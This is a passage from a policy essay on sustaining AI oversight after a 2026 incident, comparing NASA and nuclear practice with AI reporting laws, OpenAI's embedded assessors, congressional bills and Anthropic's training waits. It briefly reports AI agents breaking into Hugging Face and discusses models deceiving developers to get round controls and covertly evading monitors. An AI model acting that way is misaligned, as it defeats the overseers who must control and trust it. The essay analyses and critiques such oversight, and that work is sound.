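Setting a threshold in advance lets an organisation decide how it will respond before anyone is in a hurry, but managers can still waive it. In 1985 NASA's booster managers placed a formal constraint on Shuttle launches because of O-ring damage, then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

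Nuclear plants have a stricter version. Each plant's licence lists the safety equipment that has to work and how many hours the plant may run without it before shutting down. The plant's managers need the NRC's approval to change the list.

AI developers write their own thresholds and can change them. Since 2025 OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had promised not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. In February 2026 it replaced this with a weaker commitment, arguing that stopping alone would help nobody if rivals carried on. The change came five months before the Hugging Face incident and was partly a response to competition, so it would count as drift under Barkett and colleagues' test. SB 53 requires large developers to publish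 and justify any material change to their safety framework within 30 days, but it does not prevent such changes.

### Reporting duties in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce the requirement since August 2026. Some incidents like the one at Hugging Face may still fall outside the rules, as Herbosch warned.

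California's SB 53, which came into force on 1 January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most categories of incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so the duty to report the break-in under California's law would have depended on this exception.

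Both laws mainly collect reports of accidents, while NASA's system mainly collects near misses. The laws also rely on reports from the company with the most to lose by making them. An organisation playing NASA's role for AI would need technical skill and no power to punish, and it would accept reports from individual engineers. It would also need staff to act on the reports, as the collision in Washington showed.

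### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Outsiders used to test AI models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. In September Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations.

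| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether monitors would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December, unpaid |
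| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The access is narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce therefore could not tell the public about a problem like July's, which involved unreleased research models.

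According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, accused OpenAI of quietly retreating from Altman's promise. The company replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

The new terms do improve on earlier arrangements. In June METR (2026) noted that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's published evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that under the new terms OpenAI may not demand that Apollo remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can say how redactions affected its conclusions. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo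 establishes it independently.

These assessors differ from INPO in ways that matter during a quiet period. INPO is permanent, covers all American nuclear operators and affects their insurance premiums. The OpenAI pilots end within months, and OpenAI decides whether to renew them. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027 but has not settled the details. Mowshowitz also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. An assessor that might one day sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to please that company, even if it never acts on it.

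### Three bills in Congress

A law could make outside checks permanent. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals, none of which had passed by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
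| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow if the regulator sets them |

Proposals for national AI rules have changed since July. The original FRONTIER Act aimed to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

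The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a buffer that rises in good times, because the regulator could require companies to maintain a set level of human oversight as their models improve. Its emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. At the rate METR measured, the tasks that models can complete would become about 32 times longer in that time. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

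Coffee's account of bank regulation suggests that companies will have more influence over the details as public attention fades. Even in October, with the incident still fresh, Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release even harder to prevent. After the draft leaked and safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A leak in a quiet year might have drawn fewer objections.

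### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls for a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve future ones. He opposes a general pause but also proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a broader rule for pacing AI development.

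A required wait after every big advance does not depend on an accident. It gives staff time to notice a fault before it carries over to the next model, and the number of days is easy to check. But somebody still has to decide which models count as significantly stronger. If the rule covered gains of 50 per cent, a developer could make three gains of 20 per cent, which compound to 73 per cent, and never have to wait. The smaller steps would at least give people more chances to catch a problem.

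Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which let it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. This is a rare case of a company restoring its safety margin without an accident of its own, though it came only four months after OpenAI's accident.

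Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the waits in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In their forecast, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. The estimate depends on the forecasting model, but the reason for the small effect is convincing. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate and wants development to stop.

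A fixed wait also does not respond to what people learn during it. Under the adaptive limits that Koh and Sanguanmoo studied, bad news would delay the next step for longer. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait, but the company would make that decision itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly while Anthropic is winning the race.

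### What would outlast the memory of 2026

Some of these measures would stay in place unless somebody openly removed them, but others need a company to keep renewing its commitment while costs mount and nothing goes wrong.

| Measure | How it could weaken | Prospects in a long quiet period |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties in the EU and California | Repeal, or a narrower reading of what counts as serious | The duty should survive, but useful reports may dwindle |
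| OpenAI's outside assessors | OpenAI does not renew the pilots or narrows their access | Depends on the memory of 2026 |
| The congressional proposals | They never pass, or their regulator later loses staff | Fairly good if one passes soon |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | The company ends the experiment | Depends on the memory of 2026 |
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Fewer models count as significantly stronger | Fairly good if passed, with some erosion |
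| Isolation built into training systems | Engineers approve a growing list of exceptions | Better than human review, because it costs little each day |

Technical limits deserve more weight than they usually get in debates about AI oversight. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends that software outside the model decide which actions it may take, with independent verification for the riskiest. The paper has no new data, but its advice fits the history of the Shuttle's redesigned joint.

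### The case against steady oversight

Keeping oversight high all the time is expensive and can also reduce safety. American power companies that did not build reactors often burned coal instead, and coal pollution kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. Slowing AI could similarly delay medical research. These harms are hard to see, so a regulator could easily overlook them.

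False alarms wear people down. Suppose agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day, one of them dangerous, and a monitor wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000. Staff would get about 100 false alarms for each real one. If each took half an hour to check, staff would spend 50 hours a day on false alarms. After a quiet year, managers would have good reasons to make the monitor less sensitive, but they should first test the new setting with planted violations.

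Permanent rules can also become outdated. SB 53 covers models whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations, a figure that made sense in 2025. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing, those models will fall outside the law. California asks a state department to recommend updates every year, but legislators still have to pass them.

Rivals may not follow. Amodei argues that good practices spread because companies compete for staff and customers who care about them. The embedded evaluators are a partial example, since OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise within days but offered narrower access two months later. A federal law would hold American developers to the same terms, which is why the White House's 31 December deadline for them to hire outside safety auditors matters. None of this binds developers in China. The American and Chinese governments have agreed to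 set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it would not oblige anyone to slow down.
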